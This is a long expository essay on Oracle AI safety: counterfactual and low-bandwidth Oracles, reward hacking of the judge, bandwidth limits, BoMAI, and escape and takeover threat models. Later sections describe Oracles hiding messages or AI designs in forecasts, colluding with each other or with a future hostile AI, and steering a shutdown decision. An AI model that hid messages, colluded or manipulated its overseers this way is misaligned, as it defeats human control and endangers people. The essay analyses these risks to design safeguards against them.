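Dai originally wrote that reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing its task, could not happen if a secure system just computed the distance between the output and the label. Alex Turner objected in the comments that this judge is a physical machine in the same world as the Oracle. Turner compared making the judge hard to hack to making the box hard to escape, since in both cases the operators would still be running a system looking for ways to harm them. Dai replied that storing a number in memory and comparing it with another number gives the Oracle much less to attack than a human reader does. This seems right for bare numbers, but the defence would be weaker if the judge had to interpret a long text.

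The exchange led Dai to a harder problem. One trained system might try to reduce the true distance between its output and the label, while another might try to reduce the number that the judge records. They would behave identically in every training episode where hacking was impossible, so the operators could not tell from the scores which one they had. Even the first system could reduce the distance by escaping and changing the label, for example by making the company earn the profit it had predicted. The designers need a system that treats the label as beyond its influence even when it is not, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". This is a problem of *inner alignment*, which is whether a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. Dai added a note to the post saying he had changed his mind about his original claim.

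The requirement that the Oracle pursue reward only in the current episode raises a similar problem. A commenter called Ofer imagined a training method that leaves a network alone after each success and randomises it after each failure. The method uses the result of only one episode at a time, but if it ran for long enough, it would tend to keep a network that arranged its own success in later episodes. Christiano replied that most common methods are known to optimise reward within each episode, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger thought that training might still produce systems that pursue goals beyond the current episode, because such systems may be simpler or easier to find. Neither argument settles the question for systems much more capable than present ones.

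Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to deal with the problem during training. Earlier work on Oracles focused on containing a superintelligence that already existed, but they want to train the predictor inside the box so that it is unlikely to develop preferences. It learns from a fixed body of data, and the effects of its published answers never feed back into its training. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare among possible predictors and that nothing in the training favours them, and they prove that under these assumptions the chance of getting one is small. The result does not cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it depends heavily on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare.

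Even a well-behaved Oracle can learn to make self-confirming predictions if other people have Oracles too. One commenter on Dai's post imagined several groups that each build a counterfactual Oracle to predict the stock market. When one group's forecast is erased, traders can still read the other groups' forecasts and act on them. The first Oracle then trains on the effects of forecasts very like its own, and together the Oracles could drift towards the predictions that the design was meant to prevent. The groups could avoid this by sharing one random device, so that all their erasures happen at once, but competing traders would have little reason to cooperate.

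Dai also worried that the Oracle might predict that a hostile AI or government will control its reward by the time the answer is scored, and choose an answer to please that agent. After an erasure, nobody reads the answer, so it cannot help the agent gain power, and the agent would have to arise without it. The agent would also gain nothing in its own world from an unread answer. It would have to reward the Oracle to benefit a counterpart in the world where there was no erasure. That makes the danger less likely, though it depends on how such an agent would reason, which nobody knows.

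### A forecast for people who were never told

A counterfactual Oracle predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but people normally do read it. People often want this kind of prediction when they need a warning. If the Oracle predicts that 40 people will drown in Friday's storm, the city can evacuate the riverbank and save them all. The forecast then doesn't come true, but it was very useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the same point more generally, that a forecast of a future risk ought to lead people to prevent it.

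For other questions it is a defect. An investor who reads that a company will make 6 wants to know what it will make now that the forecast is public, and the answer is 7.8. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that people who ask a question already know they will read the answer, so a forecast that assumes they won't is about the wrong situation. He would rather accept that answers influence people, but he worries that several forecasts may be self-confirming, and that an Oracle choosing between them is making a decision that affects its readers' lives.

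Heitzig's solution is to have the Oracle report a set of values. The set must contain every result that could occur if a reader acted on any part of it as though that part were the whole answer, and no others. The Oracle reports the smallest set that meets these conditions. Heitzig proves that this set always exists, and that it shrinks to a single number if the answer has no effect on the result.

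In the company example, if the Oracle may report only an unbroken range, the rule makes it report "between 6 and 10.5". The range starts at the undisturbed profit of 6. Publishing 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, publishing 7.8 leads to 8.88, and so on towards 10.5. The range therefore includes the counterfactual Oracle's forecast (6), the result of publishing it (7.8) and the ordinary predictor's forecast (10.5). This assumes that profits have some upper limit, and that publishing a range never causes a reaction outside those its individual values would cause.

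The answer can be much less helpful when several forecasts would confirm themselves. Heitzig imagines a startup whose chance of success would be 10, 80 or 90 per cent if an Oracle announced that figure, and 40 per cent if it announced nothing. In his calculation, the smallest set includes 10 per cent but not 80 or 90, because reactions starting from 40 per cent push the chance down. A broader version of the rule includes all three, but the resulting range of 10 to 90 per cent is too wide to help the founder much.

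The rule also needs far more information than a counterfactual Oracle does. To apply it, the Oracle has to estimate how people would react to every set it might announce, although it sees the result of only the one it announces. Heitzig leaves open how to make these estimates reliable. He separates the network that makes them from the search that picks the answer, and scores the network only on accuracy. The network therefore doesn't choose the answer directly, but if it did optimize for the result, it could still influence it by distorting its estimates. The counterfactual Oracle has to estimate only what happens when people hear nothing, and its operators can check that estimate after each erasure.

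## The low-bandwidth Oracle: choosing from a short list of answers

A low-bandwidth Oracle can only pick its answer from a list L, which people wrote in advance and believe to be harmless. This restriction is the safeguard, because people always read the answer and the Oracle's reward depends on what happens afterwards. A counterfactual Oracle can write anything, because it gets no reward when people read its answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, L leaves out e, the output that leads to the Oracle's release, so the low-bandwidth Oracle can't give that answer even though it would still prefer it.

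The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no", and Armstrong and O'Rourke think either word is highly unlikely to get an Oracle released. For questions that need fuller answers, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allowing every shorter message. Nobody could check such a list by reading it, because even five 8-bit characters allow more than a trillion messages. Safety would therefore depend on the estimate of length.

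Unlike erasures, this design lets operators score every answer. A firm that asks one question every working day gets about 250 scored answers a year, compared with two or three when erasures happen in 1 per cent of episodes. The firm also never has to leave a useful answer sealed. But the Oracle must optimise only for the current episode, or it might give a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous together. Splitting a long answer among several Oracles carries a similar risk.

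### How the list and the reward define the question

Suppose the list contains five companies, and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They read the Oracle's choice, act on it, and rank the five companies at the end of the week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of answers on the list, and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company, with the best performer ranked 1. With five companies, the Oracle earns (5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second, 0.5 for the third, 0.25 for the fourth and 0 for the last.

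The Oracle names the company with the highest expected reward, which may not be the one most likely to come first. Suppose company A is equally likely to finish first or last, while company B is certain to finish second. The expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the Oracle names B, which has no chance of winning. If the operators instead gave a reward of 1 for naming the winner and 0 for any other company, the Oracle would name A. An investor therefore needs to know how the reward is set to understand the answer.

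The operators can describe the reward in a message that accompanies the list. Armstrong and O'Rourke think a sufficiently intelligent Oracle could also infer it, which would allow questions about things people recognise only when they see them. As an example, Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), the post that offered the $1,000, proposes giving the Oracle a list of his friends and asking which of them would surprise him most in the next fortnight. Armstrong would then judge who had, and he hoped to learn what he meant by "surprise". When people objected that an AI might then be shaping his concepts for him, he replied that he had few enough friends to limit this influence to about three bits, a choice among eight names. Another difficulty is that once the Oracle has named a friend, Armstrong will probably watch that friend more closely and notice more surprises.

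### Top answer preserving questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best. To define this, they add a blank answer, ∅, which means that the Oracle says nothing. The condition is

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

where "argmax" means the answer o′ on the list that gives the largest value. The left side is the answer that would score best if the Oracle stayed silent. The right side is the answer that scores best when the Oracle actually gives it. If they match, a low-bandwidth Oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

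Suppose the five companies' shares will rise by 10, 6, 5, 2 and 1 per cent if the Oracle says nothing, and naming a company adds 3 percentage points because a few people buy its shares. If the Oracle names the second company, its shares rise by 9 per cent, still less than the first company's 10, and the Oracle earns 0.75. If it names the first, that company's shares rise by 13 per cent and the Oracle earns 1. The announcement affects prices, but the first company is the best answer either way, so the question passes.

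The grain merchant's question fails because the best answer is "yes" if nobody hears the forecast but "no" if the whole trade does. Announcing "no" raises its chance of being right from 30 to 90 per cent. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider questions like this the worst for the design, because the Oracle can make an unlikely result likely by naming it. The share question would fail too if naming a company added 12 points. Any of the five would then come first when named, so the Oracle could earn the full reward by naming any of them.

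Secrecy helps keep the Oracle's answer from influencing its own score. In another of Armstrong's sample questions, the Oracle picks from a thousand companies and the programmer invests discreetly in its choice. One contest participant wanted to hide the choice until after the scoring. The Oracle would rank a million proposed experiments, a program would pick three at random, and people would carry them out. A panel of experts would rank the three by how much practical knowledge they had produced, without knowing the Oracle's ranking, so it could not sway them. The Oracle would score only if the two rankings agreed. But people would afterwards see the Oracle's ten favourites from the million, and there are about 2¹⁷⁷ ways to choose ten, so the bandwidth is no longer very low.

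Some questions are about things that no announcement can change. Another participant suggested asking whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area within a certain time. The operators choose a threshold p. "No" earns nothing, while "yes" earns 1/p − 1 if the earthquake happens and −1 if it doesn't. If the Oracle estimates the chance of an earthquake as x, its expected reward for "yes" is

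x(1/p − 1) − (1 − x) = x/p − 1

This is above zero only when x is greater than p. With a threshold of 10 per cent, "yes" earns 9 if there is an earthquake and −1 if there isn't. If the Oracle estimates the chance of an earthquake at 20 per cent, the expected reward for "yes" is 1, so it says "yes". At 5 per cent, the expected reward is −0.5, so it says "no". Evacuating the city after a "yes" doesn't affect whether there is an earthquake, so it doesn't change the reward. It would if the reward depended on the number of deaths.

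It is harder to tell whether an ordinary question passes the test. People hear the answer in every episode, so they never see what would have happened without it. A record of correct forecasts doesn't help, because self-confirming forecasts are also correct. The operators have to rely on what they know about how the audience reacts.

### Why fewer bits mean less influence

A short list offers some protection even when the question is badly chosen or a harmful answer has slipped through. Suppose the operators ignored the Oracle and drew an answer from the list at random. Let q be the chance that this would lead to harm. If the list has n answers, and the chances of harm from each are h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, then q is their average:

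q = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n

The chances therefore add up to n × q. None of them can be negative, so no single answer can have a greater chance of harm than n × q. The Oracle can't raise the risk above this limit, even if it identifies the worst answer and chooses it in order to cause harm.

A 10-bit answer allows 1,024 choices. If q is one in a million, the risk is at most 1,024 in a million, or about 0.1 per cent. It would be that high only if all the danger lay in one answer and the Oracle chose it. Each extra bit doubles the limit. With a one-bit answer, the limit is two in a million. With 20 bits, n × q is greater than 1, so the limit guarantees nothing.

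The limit also covers harms that nobody foresaw. One worry on LessWrong was that seeing the word "yes" might make someone sneeze, and that the sneeze might eventually affect the course of a hurricane. An Oracle that could predict this could pick the more harmful answer, but the hurricane would be at most twice as likely to strike as if a coin toss had decided the answer.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates a related point with a heap of apples. If a large heap contains one rotten apple, a person who picks at random will very probably get a good one, but someone looking for the rotten apple is more likely to find it if they can choose from more apples. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of how to estimate the error or decide on an acceptable level of risk. A low-bandwidth Oracle's operators face the same problem with q. They could not confirm that q is one in a million by drawing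 a few hundred answers at random and seeing nothing go wrong.

Selection can cause trouble even when nothing is trying to do harm. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, studied systems that generate N answers, discard those that a learned filter considers unsafe, and return the remaining answer that a second model scores highest. The filter occasionally misses unsafe answers, and if these tend to get the highest scores, the system will tend to return them. In the simplest case, where a fraction ε of all answers are unsafe but pass the filter and always outscore the safe ones, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. With ε at 1 per cent, this is 63 per cent for 100 answers and 99 per cent for 500. A list that is 99 per cent harmless may therefore be no safer than one full of dangerous answers, if the Oracle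 has any reason to prefer the remaining 1 per cent.

### Gurkenglas's factor c

A short list limits how much the Oracle can choose, but it also limits what the Oracle can say. A new mathematical proof, for example, won't fit into 10 bits. In the comments on *Contest*, a participant called Gurkenglas proposed a way to allow long answers while still limiting the choice.

The operators start with a default distribution D, which gives every acceptable answer some probability. For example, shorter answers might be more likely than longer ones, and answers of the same length equally likely. In one version of the proposal, the Oracle does not pick a single answer. It writes a program that produces answers at random, along with a proof that no answer x is more than c times as likely as it is under D:

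P(x) ≤ c × D(x)

A simple, trusted program called the checker tests the proof. If the proof is correct, people read one answer drawn from the Oracle's program. Adding up the inequality over all the harmful answers shows that the risk is at most c × q, where q is now the chance of drawing a harmful answer from D. If q is one in a million and c is 32, the Oracle has only about five bits of choice and the risk is at most 32 in a million, even if the answer is ten pages long. The ordinary list of n answers is a special case, with equal default probabilities and c = n.

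A small c is hard for the Oracle to satisfy. Suppose a theorem has 1,024 acceptable proofs, all equally likely by default. The Oracle must spread its choice over at least 32 of them if c = 32, and at least 512 if c = 2, so it cannot answer if it has found only one. The operators might then be tempted to keep raising c until it answers. Gurkenglas thought this would be disastrous if the Oracle could cooperate with itself across episodes. It could stay silent until c was large enough for the answer it wanted. Even with c = 1, when it has no choice of answer, the Oracle can still choose whether to answer, which gives it one bit.

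The timing of an answer can carry information too. If the Oracle can answer at any second within an hour, it has 3,600 times to choose from, so its timing can convey nearly 12 bits, more than a 10-bit answer does. The operators can prevent this by always delivering the answer at a fixed time.

Gurkenglas's idea builds on the *quantilizer*, a design by Jessica Taylor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, announced it in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer might rank ordinary actions and choose at random from the top 10 per cent, rather than take the best action it can find. It would then take any given action at most ten times as often as if it chose at random from all of them. Gurkenglas needs a stronger assumption, because an untrusted Oracle decides what counts as the top. Random answers must be safe whichever portion of the set the Oracle favours. Gurkenglas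 doubted that this was true of computer programs written to predict a sequence, because careful people might produce a safe one where a random draw would not. Some sets of mathematical proofs might have the same problem, since proofs can be translated into programs.

Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes filtering answers with a randomly chosen hash function, which assigns each possible answer a number from 1 to m. The Oracle doesn't have to prove anything about probabilities. The operators accept an answer only if it does the job and has one particular number, so about one in m of the answers that do the job remains. Suppose a trillion answers do the job, 10,000 of them are dangerous, and m is 100 million. About 10,000 answers remain, and the chance that any of them is dangerous is at most 10,000/100,000,000, or one in 10,000. Fischer admits it is unclear how to choose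 m in practice. If m is too small, dangerous answers get through, and if it is too large, there may be no answers left. Lowering m each time the Oracle returns no answer creates the same temptation as raising c.

### When ordinary answers are already dangerous

All these limits depend on q being small. Gwern, a commenter on Fischer's proposal, argued that q is not small for ambitious plans. Suppose researchers ask an Oracle for a plan to cure cancer, using rented computers and a database. They check the plan thoroughly and find nothing suspicious, but they forget to change the database's default password. Outsiders break in, copy the Oracle and use it without restrictions. The Oracle didn't cause the break-in, but it had no reason to mention the password, since a leak doesn't interfere with curing cancer.

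Fischer replied that this was an ordinary computer security problem that people could handle by keeping the Oracle's computer off the internet. He thought removing a superintelligent adversary from the problem was still very useful. Gwern answered that people had connected language models to the internet anyway, and that a single bit of choice could matter a great deal. An Oracle choosing between two respectable databases might pick the one that users more often leave unprotected.

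Another commenter pointed out that this example gives the Oracle more than one bit in Fischer's sense, because it lets the Oracle pick out the one detail that matters. If only two complete plans remain after the random selection, the Oracle can choose between them but cannot redesign either. This is correct, but the restriction helps only if insecure plans are rare. If half of all plausible plans would leak, at least one of two randomly selected plans has a 75 per cent chance of leaking, and an Oracle aiming for a leak could choose it.

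The same is true of a list written by people. A company's name is harmless in itself, but "plan B" may stand for 200 pages of instructions that its authors have misunderstood, and the Oracle needs only one bit to choose it. Restricting the Oracle to a list prevents it from inserting a trap, but does not remove an exploitable mistake that is already in the plan.

### The argument that "yes" and "no" are enough

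An argument posted on LessWrong tries to show that even an Oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could take control. The Oracle wants to maximise some function φ. It first answers correctly for long enough to gain people's trust. It also works out the best procedure for maximising φ. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, which the Oracle can convey by answering questions like "Is the first bit 1?" People trust the answers and carry out the procedure without realising what it is for.

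The low-bandwidth design protects well against an Oracle that tries to release a program one bit at a time. Each episode is separate, so an Oracle that cares only about its current reward has no reason to build up trust for later. The Oracle also doesn't choose the questions, and one commenter doubted that anyone would keep asking for the next bit of an unknown program.

spenser n, another commenter, replied that a bad actor would. Such a person could request a program for world domination, ask whether its first bit is a 1, then ask about the second bit, and so on to the end. Ten pages would take 240,000 questions, which a simple script could send. Here the Oracle needs no plan of its own. The attacker would have some trouble rewarding it, since nobody can tell whether the first bit is right before seeing the rest of the program. But if the attacker can find a way to score each bit, or the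 Oracle tries to be helpful without a reward, the limit of one bit per answer is only an inconvenience. A limit on the total number of questions would do more.

An Oracle may also have a reason to give a harmful answer in a single episode if its reward depends on events that the answer can affect. A participant in *Contest* raised this problem with a proposal in which the Oracle chooses from a list of possible actions and judges score the consequences later. If one action would stop a hostile AI from arising, the Oracle might recommend a different one, expecting the hostile AI to take over and give the Oracle the maximum reward.

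Suppose a government asks whether to shut down a suspicious AI project, and judges will score the result in a year. If the Oracle answers "yes", the project ends and the Oracle expects a reward of 0.7. If it answers "no", there is an 80 per cent chance that the project's AI takes over and sets the reward to 1, and otherwise the judges give 0.5. The expected reward for "no" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the Oracle says "no". It needs only one bit to do this, and doesn't have to escape or write a persuasive message. The risk of a takeover is exactly the limit of n × q, since choosing by coin toss would have led to a takeover 40 per cent of the time and the Oracle has doubled that to 80 per cent.

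## Asking more than one question

An Oracle's owner would want to ask it more than one question, and other people would probably own Oracles too. Both designs protect only one answer at a time. An Oracle might use one answer to increase its reward on later questions, or several Oracles might give answers that are dangerous only in combination.

### Why the reward must end with the episode

A counterfactual Oracle earns nothing in an episode when people read its answer. If it also cares about later episodes, it can use that answer to improve them. In the grain merchant's case, an honest "yes" had an expected reward of 0.007 and "no" had 0.003, so a misleading "no" costs the Oracle 0.004. Suppose "no" would persuade the merchant to give up wheat and ask about rice, whose price is easier to predict. The Oracle's average score after an erasure would then rise from 0.7 to 0.9 for each of the next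 100 questions. The merchant reads the answer 99 per cent of the time, so the expected gain is

0.99 × 100 × 0.01 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.198

This is about 50 times the loss, so the Oracle would still answer "no" if it cared about future rewards only 3 per cent as much as the current one.

A low-bandwidth Oracle could likewise spread a dangerous message across many permitted answers, so both of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs depend on the Oracle optimizing only for its current reward.

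The operators must settle that reward by the time the episode ends. After reading some early entries to *Contest*, Armstrong asked participants to state how long each episode would last and how they would calculate the result. If a city asks which bridge design will last longest and the episode ends after a year, someone has to estimate the result long before any bridge fails. The Oracle will then predict that estimate, which may be wrong.

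### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed using a locked door to separate episodes. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to leave, the computer enters a reward of 0 for any remaining steps and ends the episode before the door opens.

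BoMAI tries to maximize its reward in the current episode. It can influence the outside world only through the operator, who cannot act there until the rewards are final, so taking over the world would gain it no reward. Unlike a counterfactual Oracle, BoMAI can hold a conversation with someone who reads every answer. But the operator has to judge its work without leaving the room, so BoMAI is better suited to proving a mathematical theorem than to forecasting the price of wheat in three months.

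The difficulty is that BoMAI has to learn where its rewards come from. It considers many models of the world and plans with the most probable one given its experience. In one model, the reward is the number the operator types. In another, it is the number in the computer's memory, which someone might change after the operator leaves. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the past equally well. But an agent that planned with the second model would have a reason to trick the operator into arranging for someone to change that number.

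Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI give less initial weight to models that need more memory to compute what happens during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells for this gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 1/2, ten extra cells make a model 1,024 times less probable at the start. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and an agent that plans with such a model expects no benefit from influencing that world.

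In BoMAI's safety theorem, a model is *benign* if the rewards in an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode have caused. The probability that BoMAI plans only with benign models from some episode onwards approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof assumes that BoMAI's set of models includes a true one, that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.

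The assumption about memory is plausible, because keeping track of a room and the world outside it should take more memory than keeping track of the room alone. The evidence for it is thin. On a public leaderboard of learning programs, the better-performing ones used more memory in larger environments, which supports the general idea but not the exact assumption.

The theorem also sets no date by which BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would probably be safe from early on, because it would quickly learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives.

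Even a safe BoMAI could earn a high reward with a convincing but wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues do not consider this dangerous, because the operators can discover the mistake later and, in a new episode, ask for the best argument against the next proposal. This works if they discover the mistake before they act on the answer. BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it a high reward. But it would need the operator's help to carry out the threat, and he could prevent the damage by doing nothing after he left.

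### Several questions under one erasure

A counterfactual Oracle can safely answer many questions in the same episode. Armstrong and O'Rourke add up the scores:

R = I_E × (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m))

After an erasure, nobody reads any of the m answers, so the Oracle does best by giving its honest expectation for each. If there is no erasure, the operators can shut the Oracle down and immediately start another with new questions.

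The operators can also ask the Oracle which result is most likely and how likely it is. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of winning an election. The Oracle names one and gives a probability o, and the operators set I to 1 if that candidate wins and 0 otherwise. Scoring the answer by squared error, −(I − o)², would work badly. If the Oracle gives the honest probability p, its expected score is −p(1 − p), which is −0.25 for the favourite and −0.16 for the outsider. The Oracle would therefore name the outsider, because that result is easiest to predict.

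A score of 2Io − o² fixes this. Its expected value is 2po − o², which reaches its maximum of p² when o = p. The Oracle can expect 0.25 for naming the favourite, 0.09 for the second candidate and 0.04 for the outsider. It therefore names the favourite and gives a probability of 50 per cent.

### A 10-bit answer from two 5-bit Oracles

Low-bandwidth Oracles are harder to combine because people read their answers before the rewards are decided. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which needs 10 bits. The operators could ask Oracle A for the first 5 bits and Oracle B for the last 5.

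Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 1,023, and number 700 would lead people to release both Oracles. In binary, 700 is 1010111100, so Oracle A can send 10101 and Oracle B can send 11100. Each half is one of 32 permitted messages and is harmless by itself, but together they form the one answer the operators needed to prevent. If neither Oracle has received its reward when people read the full message, both gain from being released.

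The split is safer if the operators can check the first half independently. Suppose a city has a burst water pipe in one of 1,024 streets, divided into 32 districts of 32 streets. Oracle A names a district, and engineers measure the water pressure there. They reward Oracle A based on the result and shut it down before asking Oracle B for the street. Oracle A gains nothing from what happens afterwards, so it has no reason to begin a dangerous message. Oracle B could still finish one if the correct district happened to be the right beginning, but it cannot rely on Oracle A to arrange this.

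Many questions can't be split into halves that the operators can check separately. If the 1,024 answers are drugs in alphabetical order, the first 5 bits only narrow the choice to 32 drugs with similar names. The operators can't tell whether this half is right until they have tested a particular drug, so they can't determine either reward before they have read both halves.

### No second Oracle after an erasure

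After an erasure, the operators of a counterfactual Oracle may want to ask a second Oracle the same question. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this because the first Oracle might predict it. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the two Oracles' answers. The operators want E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected result when nobody reads either answer. The first Oracle instead predicts E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of the second Oracle's answer if people are likely to read it.

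Consider the company whose profit rises from 6 to 7.8 when people read a forecast of 6. Suppose the operators respond to an erasure by asking one replacement Oracle, which forecasts 6 and also has a 1 per cent chance of erasure. The first Oracle then predicts 0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 = 7.782 instead of 6.

The result is worse if the operators keep asking new Oracles until they get an answer. Someone always publishes a forecast eventually, so no Oracle can predict what would happen without one. If all the Oracles give the same forecast, it must be 10.5, the self-confirming forecast that the ordinary predictor learned, and erasures no longer prevent it.

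### Messages from a later AI

The rule against a second Oracle applies only when it is asked the same question. A participant called cousin_it showed in *Contest* that other questions can cause trouble too. In his entry, a counterfactual Oracle predicts a message from people to their past selves. If there is an erasure, they wait a week and then write the most useful message they can. It might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters, and the writers can decide what matters after seeing the week's events.

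People might want to look further ahead by passing messages back in stages, and cousin_it immediately warned against this. Suppose people consult Oracles like this every day. When one Oracle's answer is erased, they still read the others. When they write their message a week later, they have just read a prediction of what people will write the week after that, and they can copy part of it into their own. By repeating this about 520 times, they could pass a message back ten years.

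If a hostile AI takes over in ten years, it can write the last message in the chain, and might make it so persuasive or apparently useful that people copy it at every step. Someone who reads the message today and follows its instructions could then cause the hostile AI to arrive years earlier. This could happen even if every Oracle in the chain predicted honestly. The danger would be greater if researchers relied on Oracles to build a safe AI. The Oracles predict a world where people lack some of the Oracles' answers, so researchers in that world would be less likely to succeed, and a hostile AI would be more likely to appear.

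At first, cousin_it suggested using only short-range Oracles and never asking one while the prediction period of another was still running. He saw that this rule would need worldwide cooperation and that people would be tempted to break it, so he concluded that nobody should use Oracles with long answers at all. Dai thought this was too categorical, because the alternatives might be worse. The hostile AI would also have to care about changing a world other than its own, as in Dai's earlier worry about an agent that rewards the Oracle.

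The discussion then led to a better rule. Whenever an Oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure, people stop using all Oracles for N days. The world the Oracle predicts then contains no new messages from beyond the prediction period, so the chain cannot start. People can use Oracles as often as they like when there are no erasures, and insurance could compensate customers for the occasional interruption.

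How much time a firm loses to stopping depends on how far ahead its Oracle predicts. Suppose the firm asks one question a day and erasures happen in 1 per cent of episodes, so that it can ask 100 questions on average before it has to stop. It can use its Oracle about 93 per cent of the time if the predictions are one week ahead, but only about a fifth of the time if they are a year ahead. Competitors would have to stop as well, since messages could travel through their Oracles too.

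The rule does not help if a hostile AI appears before the N days are over, because the AI can write the message itself. If there is a 1 per cent chance of this, anyone who reads a predicted message has about a 1 per cent chance of reading one written by the hostile AI. Asking for less information reduces the risk. For example, people could ask only whether there is more than a 20 per cent chance that their future message will recommend a certain line of research. A hostile AI that appears in 1 per cent of futures can change this chance by at most about one percentage point, so it can affect the answer only if the chance is already close to 20 per cent.

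### Armstrong's version of the chain

Armstrong analysed a version of the problem in which the Oracle helps the hostile AI for a reward. Suppose a counterfactual Oracle predicts a share price two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take control tomorrow. After an erasure, this AI could move the share price to match the forecast. In return, the Oracle would use the last digits of its forecast to hide a message that leads people who read it to build a hostile AI earlier. If another Oracle had made a two-day prediction the day before, the earlier AI could offer it the same deal, and so on back in time.

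The message has to fit into the answer, and a forecast rounded to four digits can convey only about 13 bits. The hostile AI also has to appear before the Oracle's episode ends, because the Oracle's objective doesn't cover anything later. Armstrong first thought that such a chain could only hasten the arrival of a hostile AI that would have appeared anyway, but he later decided that cooperating Oracles could create one directly.

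He suggested several ways to break the chain. The operators could limit predictions to a few minutes ahead, which would leave a hostile AI very little time to take over. Everyone could agree on a date that no prediction period may include, so that no message could cross it. A random device could erase the answers of all Oracles with overlapping prediction periods at once, but someone would have to know which Oracles these were.

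Another of his suggestions uses the Oracle's reward to discourage it from cooperating with a hostile AI. Suppose an Oracle makes weekly predictions for a year, and each week's reward is worth half as much as the previous week's. The operators finalise the rewards only at the end of the year, and they cancel all of them if they have to shut the Oracle down. A hostile AI that takes over after ten weeks can influence less than a thousandth of the possible reward. If helping it carried even a 1 per cent risk of a shutdown, the Oracle would expect to lose more reward than it gained. The scheme depends on people noticing the takeover in time and keeping control of the shutdown system.

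### Oracles that cooperate without communicating

Two counterfactual Oracles could create a hostile AI without help from the future and without exchanging messages. Each hides the design of an AI in its answer, and people who read the answer build the AI. If the other Oracle's answer has been erased, the new AI makes that Oracle's prediction come true.

Suppose their erasures are independent and each happens in 1 per cent of episodes. An honest answer earns 0.9 after an erasure if nothing interferes. If the other Oracle's AI takes over, it gives 1 for an answer with a hidden design and 0 for an honest one. A hidden design earns 0 if no such AI appears. Oracle A's expected rewards are then:

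| | Oracle B is honest | Oracle B hides a design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Oracle A is honest | 0.009 | 0.00009 |
| Oracle A hides a design | 0 | 0.0099 |

Oracle A does best by doing what it expects Oracle B to do, whether that is being honest or hiding a design. Both Oracles get a higher reward if they cooperate against their operators than if they are both honest.

What the Oracles do depends on how they make decisions. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent considers only what its own choice causes. Oracle A can't cause Oracle B to hide a design, so it has no reason to start hiding one itself. But if the two Oracles run the same program, each might reason that the other will reach the same conclusion. Each would then compare 0.0099 with 0.009 and hide a design. *Functional decision theory* allows this reasoning because it treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other agents may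 also be running.

Building an Oracle that uses causal decision theory isn't enough if someone else builds a different kind. Oracle B could commit itself to hiding a design. If Oracle A can read Oracle B's program and see this commitment, its best response will be to hide one too. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes the behaviour designers want as "consequence-blindness", which requires an Oracle to use causal decision theory and also ignore its influence on other agents.

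Armstrong's remedy was an Oracle that rejects all deals. Oracle A first works out what Oracle B would do if Oracle A sent a blank message. Oracle B would gain nothing by hiding a design, so it would be honest. Oracle A then treats Oracle B's honesty as fixed and chooses its own best answer, which is also honest. Oracle B might try to defeat this by pretending it would hide a design whatever happened, or its builder might have designed it to do so. Oracle A would have to recognise such a commitment as an attempt to force a deal and ignore it. Armstrong also expected an agent like this to build a successor that reasoned differently, since refusing every deal means losing useful ones.

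If the Oracles shared one random device, people would never read one Oracle's answer while the other's was erased, so the opportunity in the table would disappear. The Oracles would also have to believe that no others existed. An Oracle that suspected others existed could hide in its answer the design of an AI that would look for them and reward any that would have done the same.

Low-bandwidth Oracles need less sophisticated reasoning to produce a dangerous message together if they answer in turn. If Oracle B sees Oracle A's 5 bits before choosing its own, A can foresee that B will complete the message. Armstrong thought that Oracles using causal decision theory would be safe if they answered at the same time, without seeing each other's choices.

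### Questions inside questions

Hubinger, writing as evhub, entered a proposal in *Contest* that deliberately makes Oracles depend on each other. It is based on *iterated amplification*, a training method in which a person answers hard questions with an AI's help, the AI learns to imitate those answers, and the person uses the improved AI to answer harder questions.

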